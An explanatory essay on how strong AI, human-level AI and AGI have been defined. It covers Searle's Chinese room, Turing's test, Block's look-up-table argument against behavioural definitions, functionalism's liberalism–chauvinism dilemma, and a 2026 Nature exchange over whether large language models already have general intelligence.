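# Defining strong AI and human-level intelligence: why functional definitions are hard to fix

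## What do "strong AI", "human-level AI" and "AGI" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that builds machines to do things people need intelligence for, such as playing chess or diagnosing an infection. For much of the field's history, each system did one such job. Three terms name larger aims: "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means a machine with general ability, "human-level AI" means one with ability equal to a person's, and "strong AI" originally meant one that really has a mind. Attempts to define what would qualify go back to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a conversational test. The three terms come from separate arguments, and a machine could meet one definition without meeting another, though writers often treat them as synonyms.

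### Strong and weak AI

The word "strong" comes from a dispute in philosophy. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) distinguished two views of programs that imitate human thinking. On the "weak" or "cautious" view, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because a psychologist who writes a theory as a program has to state it exactly and can then test it. On the strong view, a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and the program explains how people do the same. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he rejected strong AI.

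Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he didn't, as a person would. Supporters of weak AI treat the program as a model of how people fill the gaps in a story. Supporters of strong AI claim that it also understands the story, though both sides can agree about everything it prints.

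Strong AI in Searle's sense is a claim about minds and has little to do with how much a machine can do. A program that could discuss only restaurants would make the claim true if it understood a single story. The claim could still be false if a machine did every job that people do, because the machine might understand nothing. Searle's Chinese room thought experiment gives a small-scale example, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules but understands none of them. *Artificial Intelligence*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accordingly separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether machine intelligence can approach or pass the human level.

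Later writers used "strong AI" for the second question instead of the first. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for a machine with broad, human-level ability and contrasted it with "narrow AI". The meaning of "weak AI" shifted in the same way. A table of terms in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives it as another name for narrow AI, a system trained for one task or family of tasks. The philosophical sense is still in use. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey of current methods, describes AGI as fundamentally different from strong AI.

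### Where "AGI" came from

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, explains in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* why the field's original aim needed new names. The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build machines broadly comparable with the human mind. Ambitious projects, from the General Problem Solver to Japan's Fifth Generation computers, missed their declared goals, and mainstream researchers turned to practical problems and single mental functions. For a long time, researchers did not take talk of "thinking machines" seriously. People who kept the original aim wanted a name that set their work apart. "Human-level AI" implied that ordinary AI was below human level, "strong AI" that it was weak, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that it was special-purpose.

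The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" had little to do with that quarrel. It appears in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on arms races that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with knowledge of all kinds, and could do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human thought. Such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared that they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent to war, and an automated war machine would not. Apart from the comparison with the brain's complexity and speed, which concerns the machinery, the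 definition is about what the systems can be used for.

The term did not spread until other people reinvented it. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) writes that he knew the title would cause trouble and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

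Goertzel avoided "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and because Searle had already given the phrase another meaning. Goertzel summarises Searle's idea as the view that whatever behaves as if it has a mind should be credited with having one. That is looser than Searle's wording, which concerns having the right program. Goertzel liked that "AGI" echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. He also conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

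A community then formed around the term "AGI", with a workshop in Bethesda in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Goertzel said that one of his main goals was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. He also found that many researchers had been hiding their AGI ambitions for fear of their reputations. The term has since spread well beyond that community. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 2024 news report that Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial definition of AGI.

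"Human-level AI" is an older term than "AGI" for the same goal. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions of "human-level AI" tended to tie the goal to a favoured method, and that he wanted a community with no such commitment. The terms also differ in meaning, since "human-level" describes how capable a system is compared with people, while "general" describes how broad its abilities are. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that the two are not equivalent because humans are not general intelligences themselves. On that view, an AGI in the literal sense would be able to do more than a human-level machine.

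Most current writers avoid the difficulty by making human-level ability part of the definition of AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It uses "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for the next stage, a system that is superhuman across virtually every domain. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology so that they can't build an ASI to do the work for them.

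Wang doubts that superintelligence is as clear an idea as it looks, because whether a machine counts as superintelligent can depend on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can obviously surpass people, because the set they can solve keeps growing while the human set stays much the same. If intelligence is a set of principles for making good use of experience, a machine that follows them may be faster and more powerful than a person, but it is doing something people already understand, and there may be no higher kind of intelligence.

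### Level and generality

A pocket calculator shows why one scale is not enough. It multiplies long numbers faster and more accurately than any person, so its level is superhuman, but it has almost no generality because it only does arithmetic. Searle gave an adding machine as an example of something that understands nothing, so if he is right, the calculator has no mind either.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turned the distinction into a grid of performance against generality. As *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises the performance levels, a "competent" system outperforms more than 50% of people, an "expert" one more than 90%, a "virtuoso" more than 99%, and a "superhuman" one everybody. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything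 else.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapts the grid in its own table, which puts calculator software at Level 0, "No AI", and the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold at Level 5, as superhuman narrow AI. On performance alone, the calculator belongs at Level 5 too. Putting it at Level 0 requires a separate judgement about which programs count as AI, and that judgement can't be derived from the percentages.

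A system can have many skills without having general intelligence. MIRI's *What is AGI?* imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, a profile rather like a human's. But it would lack general intelligence, because it could not necessarily apply what it learned in one domain to another or handle a problem nobody had prepared it for. Wang reports that many AGI researchers think special-purpose and general-purpose systems differ in kind, so that combining any number of special-purpose systems would not produce a general-purpose one.

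Recent definitions require both breadth and depth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, requires versatility and proficiency. Current systems can have depth without enough breadth. Genewein and colleagues describe today's models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and they expect the first AGI to already be well above human level on many tasks.

### Functional definitions

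Gubrud, Legg and Morris all give functional definitions, meaning that they define their subject by what it does. A clock, for example, is a device that keeps time and shows it. Water clocks, pendulum clocks and quartz watches work by quite different means, but all of them fit because the definition doesn't specify a mechanism. It also doesn't specify how accurate a clock must be. A clock that loses a minute a day is still a clock, and one that loses five hours a day probably isn't, but somebody has to choose the cut-off, usually with a purpose in mind.

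Functionalism applies the same idea to the mind. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role, which consists of what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what it leads to. On this view, pain is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that in turn produces distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Different materials could fill the same role, just as different mechanisms can keep time. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Computers are a similar case. Engineers have built them from relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, and Charles Babbage designed one with cogwheels in the 1830s. Apart from differences in speed, each can in principle carry out the same computations. This comparison does not prove functionalism, though, because the fact that a program can move from one computer to another doesn't show that thinking is a program, which is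 the claim Searle disputed.

Someone who accepts the functional approach still has to decide which aspect of a person the machine should match. To lay out the options, Wang describes any agent as three sequences over time: its percepts *P* (inputs), internal states *S*, and actions *A* (outputs).

| Wang's name for the approach | What has to resemble the human case |
|---|---|
| Structure | Everything: *P*, *S* and *A* |
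| Behaviour | Input and output only: *P* and *A* |
| Capability | The solutions to certain problems: particular actions for particular percepts |
| Function | The rule *f* that leads from a problem to a solution in one faculty, such as reasoning or learning |
| Principle | The rule *F* that leads from a whole history of percepts to a whole course of action |

None of these mentions neurons, and a silicon copy of a brain could meet even the first. But they still classify ordinary cases differently. Within arithmetic, a calculator meets the capability standard because it can do what people do. It fails the behaviour standard because a person doing long division is slow and makes slips. It also fails the principle standard because its answer to a sum doesn't depend on what it has met before. Wang concludes that the five approaches amount to different fields of research that share the name AI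 for historical reasons. "Functional definition" therefore covers several kinds of definition, and a writer who asks for one still has to specify which kind.

### Definitions and tests

Defining a clock means stating what a clock is, while testing one means comparing it with a time signal. The two can give different results. A stopped clock passes a single check made at one of the two times a day when it is right, and a working clock fails if its face is covered. A test gives evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on the test.

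Turing's test is the best-known example of this confusion. Wang points out that Turing offered it only as a sufficient condition for thinking, though the public has widely taken it as the definition of AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a qualifying test, not a disqualifying one. A machine that passed would deserve to count as thinking, but one that failed might still think, since Turing granted that a machine might think in a way very different from a person's.

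MIRI's explainer defines general intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals efficiently across many domains. It separately lists possible tests, in what looks like rising order of difficulty: fool half the judges in a half-hour conversation; walk into an unfamiliar American house and make coffee; enrol at a university and earn a degree; and do the economically important jobs that people do. MIRI provisionally adopts the last test, which comes from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, and expects to pick another within twenty years.

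There is good reason to treat such tests as provisional. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Machines later beat the best human players, but those machines could only play chess. People could conclude that chess was a bad test and keep their idea of general intelligence. Anyone who had defined intelligence as winning at chess would have had to call the machines intelligent or give up the definition.

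An operational definition deliberately gives up that way out. It defines the term by a test and a pass mark, which settles whether a given machine qualifies, but people can still argue about whether the test was the right one. The psychologist E. G. Boring gave an extreme example in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure.

### Seventy definitions, and how to choose

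*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes Boring's line among 71 definitions, of which 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They summarized these features as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and also turned that sentence into a mathematical formula.

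The definitions do agree, but less than the summary suggests. The word "goal" occurs in half of the AI researchers' definitions but in none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups, where the most common word is "learn", which appears in 12. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition implicitly includes learning and understanding, because an agent would need them to succeed in many environments. That may be true, but it makes learning a means to intelligence rather than part of it. They had also worked out their own definition beforehand, and it is one of the 71. Their reading shows that a single sentence can cover most of what people have said about intelligence, but not that most people had that definition in mind.

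Wang would call a survey of this kind a route to a "dictionary definition", a description of how people use a word. A researcher who wants to build something needs a "working definition", which lays down how to use it. To judge one, Wang borrows four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for defining probability:

- **Similarity** to common usage. The definition must fit a normal human being, must not rule out animals or aliens in advance, and should exclude things like a sorting program, which most people don't consider intelligent.
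- **Exactness.** It should draw a sharp boundary, or say how to measure degrees, without leaning on words as vague as "mind" or "thinking".
- **Fruitfulness.** It should give research a clear goal and help a designer decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out.
- **Simplicity.**

Improving a definition on one of these criteria usually makes it worse on another. Boring's definition is simple, and it is exact once the tests are chosen. But psychologists designed those tests for people, so the definition doesn't fit the ordinary idea that a dog or a machine might be intelligent. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" is simple and close to common usage, but it is inexact because it doesn't specify which problems are hard. A common repair is to count only problems that nobody but a human can solve. This makes the definition more exact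 but unworkable as a research goal, because every success removes a problem from the list, which is why people say that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Legg and Hutter's definition is inexact in a similar way because of the word "wide". Making it exact requires specifying which environments count and how much weight each one gets, which makes the definition longer and less obviously what anyone meant by "intelligent".

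Wang accepts that no formula settles which definition to choose. The choice depends on a weighted sum of criteria, and researchers set the weights according to what they value. He defends his own definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", largely for its fruitfulness, arguing that it explains many features of cognition and gives the field a foundation.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that didn't depend on relating it to human intelligence. He answered "Not yet," because nobody could yet characterise in general which kinds of computational procedure should be called intelligent. Researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others, so he preferred to call a program "somewhat intelligent" rather than give a yes or no answer about whether it was intelligent.

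McCarthy defined intelligence without reference to humans, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The "computational part" is hard to isolate. A bulldozer also helps its owner achieve goals, and separating the contribution of intelligence from that of strength or calculating speed requires the account of mechanisms that McCarthy said was missing. Legg and Hutter don't need that account because they measure results, regardless of how the agent achieves them. McCarthy complained that chess programs substitute huge amounts of computation for understanding. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, every game such a program wins counts toward its intelligence, and its only shortcoming is that it can do nothing else.

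## Can intelligence be defined by behaviour alone, whatever the system is made of?

McCarthy's complaint about chess programs assumes that it matters how a machine gets its results, but a behavioural definition considers only what a system does in response to what it meets. In Wang's scheme, this means looking at the percepts *P* and actions *A* and ignoring the internal states *S*. Any such definition is substrate-neutral, meaning that it applies equally to brains, computers and anything else that behaves the same way. But a definition can be substrate-neutral without being behavioural. For example, it can require a certain kind of information processing, which neurons and transistors might both carry out. Many critics of behavioural definitions have no objection to silicon minds but do object to leaving out the processing.

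### Turing's substitute for a definition

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, declined to define "think". He wrote that if ordinary usage fixed the word's meaning, we would find out whether machines think by something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game. A man and a woman, out of an interrogator's sight, type answers to the interrogator's questions. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a wrong guess and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before.

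The players type their answers, which hides their voices and everything else about them except what they say. The interrogator can still ask about anything, so the game can test background knowledge and reasoning as well as skill with words, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

An essay in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines* treats Turing's game as an influential behaviourist definition of intelligence, meant to cover people, machines and anything else intelligent. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, notes that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title, but still finds it natural to read Turing as holding that intelligence consists in behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances.

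In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, the engineers Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) argue for the strictest version of this idea, that a definition of intelligence should mention only a system's inputs and outputs. They borrow from black-box testing, in which a tester checks a product's outputs for given inputs without seeing how it works, so that knowledge of the design can't bias the result. In their view, definitions from philosophy and psychology were developed around humans and animals and are poorly suited to machines. A black-box definition also rules out the objection that a machine doesn't think the way humans do, because it doesn't consider how the system works internally.

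Their own formula doesn't stay outside the box. In simplified form it is

*I* = α*K* + β*Q*/(γ*t*) + *L*

where *K* measures how well the system's internal model of the world matches the real one, *Q* measures how close its chosen actions bring the world to its goal, *t* is the time it takes to choose them, and *L* measures how much the system improves with experience. The Greek letters are weights that somebody has to choose. *K* concerns what is inside the system, and an observer could only infer it from the outputs. Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit that they haven't worked out how to measure the terms. They also say that a program could look up the best output for every possible input and so be extremely skilled without any other intelligence. That may well be right, but a black-box tester would have no way of knowing that the program was looking anything up.

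### Block's look-up table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) had already used a look-up table to argue against all purely behavioural definitions of intelligence. Block first repaired the behavioural definition so that he would be attacking its best version. If being intelligent simply means passing Turing's test, then the test can't be wrong, and it makes no sense to ask whether a machine failed for some irrelevant reason. Human judges are also easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords, so any remark about a father produced a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

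Judges can also be too perceptive, and mark down an intelligent machine for its mechanical style. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, explains that the test measures whether people think a machine behaves like a person. People sometimes behave unintelligently, and a machine that does complicated sums quickly and correctly is behaving intelligently but not like a person.

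Block therefore dropped the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without bringing in intelligence. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, since a paralysed person, or a clever one playing dumb, has the capacity without showing it. On the repaired definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. Block then described a machine that has this capacity:

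1. Take every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. There are a great many, but the number is finite.
2. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as a conversation in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To keep the replies convincing, they might answer as one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. They record these strings on tape.
4. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
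5. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it counts as intelligent under the repaired definition. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

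The machine would also pass a test of learning, such as the one Sritriratanarak and Garcia add, because each of its replies depends on the whole conversation so far. If the interrogator explains a new card game in the first ten minutes, the machine can discuss a hand correctly in the next ten, because the programmers anticipated both the explanation and the hand. Block extends the argument beyond typed conversation. He argues that an intelligent creature could have eyes like film cameras, which pass on pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures fit into a given time, so programmers could in principle catalogue those too and give a robot a prepared response to each.

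Block defends his use of "intelligent" against critics who might say he has given the word a new meaning. In his example, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Anyone who found this out would stop thinking Jones a genius, without changing what they meant by the word. Block also rejects the worry that every machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. A machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as people do whatever they owe to their parents. The look-up machine, by contrast, only repeats what its programmers thought of, including its best pun.

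But Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, so its human source isn't quite the problem. In his view, it lacks enough "richness" in its processing, though he admits that he can't say much about what richness is. He can refute the definition without saying more, just as we can reject a definition of life that covers paper clips without having a better one. But he doesn't offer a definition to replace it.

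*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, makes it so. If that is right, a more careful description of behaviour might be enough to define intelligence. The machine's behaviour has limits, since it has no information about events after the recording and can't continue a conversation past the length of its strings. Block thinks these limits don't show a lack of intelligence, because people have similar ones. A castaway knows no recent news, and no human could pass a test lasting 500 years.

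### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

A typed conversation of 1,000 characters fills well under a page. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible strings of that length. The observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a machine that stored one string on every atom could hold only a minute fraction of the strings.

Leaving out nonsensical strings doesn't help much. Block considers an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, each 20 words long, and supposes that 10¹⁵ such sentences make sense. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. A more compact design stores the conversations as a tree with one prepared reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's remarks create branches. But the interrogator can type anything, so if half of the 1,000 characters are the interrogator's, the tree still has more than 10⁷¹⁵ paths.

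Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The definition he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, so one coherent case of sensible replies without intelligence refutes it, even if that case could never occur. He adds that the limits on the machine come from physics, such as how much information fits into a given space. In a universe with infinitely divisible matter, the tapes might fit inside a head. Human psychology could be the same there as here, so the definition can't be a law of psychology either.

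This reply works against anyone who claims to have analysed the concept of intelligence, but it has less force against someone who wants one of Wang's working definitions to sort the machines that engineers might actually build. No such machine could be a complete look-up table, so one that can talk sensibly for an hour about anything must be doing something cleverer than retrieval. The philosopher Daniel Dennett put a version of this point to Block. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. One could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion.

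Block answers that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the processing. The condition is also hard to state. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may fail it, since human brains may only postpone the explosion long enough for practical purposes. If postponing it is enough, some version of his machine might pass. Real people misread questions, get bored and talk about themselves, so a machine that only had to match them could work with a smaller tree and some of ELIZA's tricks.

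The arithmetic makes behaviour good evidence of intelligence, but it can't make behaviour the definition. Someone who uses the laws of physics to infer from a machine's behaviour that a certain crude process can't have produced it already thinks that the process matters.

### Too loose or too tight

A natural repair is to require the right internal organisation as well as the right behaviour. Functionalism does this by defining a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states. Block illustrates the simplest version with a two-state machine that sells a Coke for a dime. In the first state, a dime gets a Coke, while a nickel gets nothing and puts the machine into the second state. In the second state, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. Any device with this pattern has these two states, however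 it is built. On this version of functionalism, a mind is a much larger pattern of the same kind.

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), argued that functional definitions of mind face a dilemma between liberalism, which credits minds to things that have none, and chauvinism, which denies minds to things that have them. His example of liberalism is the nation of China, with each of a billion people given a two-way radio and one small job. When satellites overhead display a certain letter and a certain signal arrives, the person sends a set output and changes the letter. The radios connect the people to an artificial body. For an hour, the system could follow the same pattern as a particular person's mind. Functionalists would then have to say that it has that person's mental states, including pain if the person is in pain, and Block finds this absurd. He doesn't think the system's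 slowness matters, since people might one day meet intelligent creatures whose conversations show up only in time-lapse films.

A functionalist could tighten the definition by requiring the same processes that scientific psychology finds in humans. This would exclude Martians who enjoyed human films, wrote for human journals and traded with people for years, if psychologists then found that their minds used different processes. Block calls this exclusion "crude human chauvinism". A psychology that covered every possible creature would solve the problem, but he sees no way of knowing whether one is possible.

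The same dilemma arises when the definition has to specify what counts as an input or an output. Defining them as nerve impulses excludes machines. Defining them as movements of arms and legs excludes snakes, as well as a badly burned patient who can communicate only through electrical patterns in the brain. Numbering the inputs and outputs without describing them excludes too little. In Block's example, a rich enough sheik could arrange the finances of Bolivia so that credits, debits and growth rates followed the pattern of his own mind, and Block treats it as given that the economy of Bolivia has no mental states. He doesn't claim to have proved that no description could work, but he thinks it is up to functionalists to find one.

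Chauvinism is the more serious side of the dilemma for a definition of intelligence, because a list of required processes that starts from human psychology may exclude a machine that solves the same problems in another way. Block's doubts about the nation of China matter less here, since they are mainly about felt qualities, such as the hurtfulness of pain, and a person could hold that the system reasons but feels nothing. Psychologism avoids chauvinism by ruling out certain processes without requiring any particular one. It therefore gives a reason to deny that a look-up table is intelligent, but no way to establish that any system is.

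### The Chinese room

In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, a man who knows only English is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back good answers without knowing that they are answers, and the people outside think he speaks Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the narrow conclusion is that a program can make a computer appear to understand language without producing real understanding. The broad conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can only simulate.

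The systems reply, the first objection listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, holds that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outdoors. He would then contain the whole system, but Searle argued that he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

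Defenders of the systems reply don't accept that this settles the matter. If somebody asks the man in English what the Chinese story was about, he has no idea, though the answers he writes in Chinese describe the plot accurately. Arguably, two sets of beliefs are at work in one head, and his ignorance in English shows nothing about the second set. Further questioning can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree about every answer the man would give.

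The Chinese room argument is about understanding, so it bears on intelligence only for people who already count understanding as part of intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems or achieve goals, the room has some, though it works slowly, and the argument does not threaten a behavioural definition. Block uses "intelligence" to mean something closer to having thought or reason, and a room that understood nothing would probably not be intelligent in that sense.

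Searle's Chinese room argument is also much broader than Block's argument. Block objects to one crude kind of processing and allows that a richer kind could make a machine intelligent. Searle objects to every program, however rich, because he argues that rules for handling symbols never supply their meaning. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that large language models (LLMs), systems trained mainly to predict text, fatally undermine the Chinese room. Their fluency alone can't do this, because Searle assumed fluent answers from the start, so the case has to rest on what happens inside the models.

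### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

These arguments came back in February 2026, when four researchers at the University of California San Diego applied the behavioural approach to existing systems. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in the title of their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They used a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They accepted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but thought they could rely on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

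Chen and colleagues mainly argue that fairness requires judging machines as we judge people. People infer one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads to check for understanding. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, reports that Chen and colleagues sorted this evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, where judges in a 2025 Turing test took one LLM for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as achieving gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the best LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and argued that most individual people are credited with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

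In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. In a 1964 experiment, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but it doesn't follow that they could reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also cite a 2025 comparison of how humans and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the uncertainty was stated in the input.

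The second example supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. The models' overconfidence showed up in what they wrote, so a finer measure of behaviour revealed a difference that the final rating, a coarse measure, did not. Similarly, an experimenter could find the limits of the pigeons' ability by giving them a different kind of task. Examples like these are good reasons to distrust easy tests and to use varied, unfamiliar ones. They don't show that two systems could behave alike in every test and still differ in intelligence, which is what Block's machine is meant to show. The standards that Quattrociocchi and colleagues want to uphold, such as flexibility and reliable performance in new situations, are themselves standards of behaviour.

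### Where the system came from

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made a more radical objection in a comment on Daily Nous. He thinks the look-up table refutes the definition Chen and colleagues start from, and he denies that they are entitled to treat machines and people alike when weighing the evidence. When Maudlin hears a person talk sensibly, he already knows that a human brain is producing the words, and he knows from his own case what such brains do. He lacks that knowledge about a computer, but he knows other things, such as that a large team of engineers built it. A shopper can normally tell real fruit at a glance, but one who learns that there are convincing fakes on the shelves should look harder, and doing so isn't bias against the fakes. Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved rather than been engineered.

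Block had made a similar point in *Troubles with Functionalism*. If somebody designed a system to mimic people, its screams and winces are poor evidence of pain, because the design is the best explanation for them. This applies with some force to LLMs, which are trained to reproduce human text. That training explains why a model might write movingly about grief whether or not it felt anything.

But the objection concerns how much behaviour proves, and some behaviour is stronger evidence than other behaviour. Mimicry explains a common remark well, but it explains a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem much less well, because there was no human proof to copy. A critic can still say that the machine recombined known techniques, but then has to explain why that description doesn't also fit most human mathematicians.

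Another commenter asked Maudlin whether output alone could ever persuade him. He replied that it could not, and that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs needn't be larger than the visible universe. He was assuming that LLMs are unintelligent. Block's look-up table shows that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence, but not which of the systems that produce it are unintelligent. An LLM also differs from Block's table because it can't hold a reply to every conversation.

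### Claims about the systems of early 2026

The critics also made claims about what AI could do in early 2026, which are separate from their point about behaviour and process. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that LLMs struggled with long chains of reasoning. They played down the models' proofs of some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models had recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) saw no evidence that LLMs could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any.

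Another commenter on Leiter Reports quoted a new paper on AI-assisted solutions to several Erdős problems. According to the paper, the right expert could easily have solved any of these problems, and some earlier AI solutions, first announced as new, were already in the literature. All these judgements concern the systems of early 2026, so they can't show what later systems can do.

Stronger results can't refute the claim that different processes can produce similar outputs. A proof is correct however its author found it, and no number of proofs could refute Block's argument, which already assumes that the behaviour is as good as anyone could ask. Stronger results would matter to the argument of Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who used weak performance as evidence that general intelligence was missing. Strong performance would then have to count as evidence in the other direction, though it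 wouldn't automatically be evidence of abilities it didn't display.

### Human tasks and human bias

Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence has a problem that doesn't depend on what happens inside the machine. Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that this is an anthropocentric bias, since people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered questions by radio, and Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not suffer because he could hardly move. (They answer the demand for autonomy in a similar way, with the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked.) But Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that they had defined general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, and humans can control their bodies. The alien might be intelligent and still not meet this definition if it couldn't do some of the things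 that humans do. Since their own definition uses a human standard, Chen and colleagues can't easily dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric.

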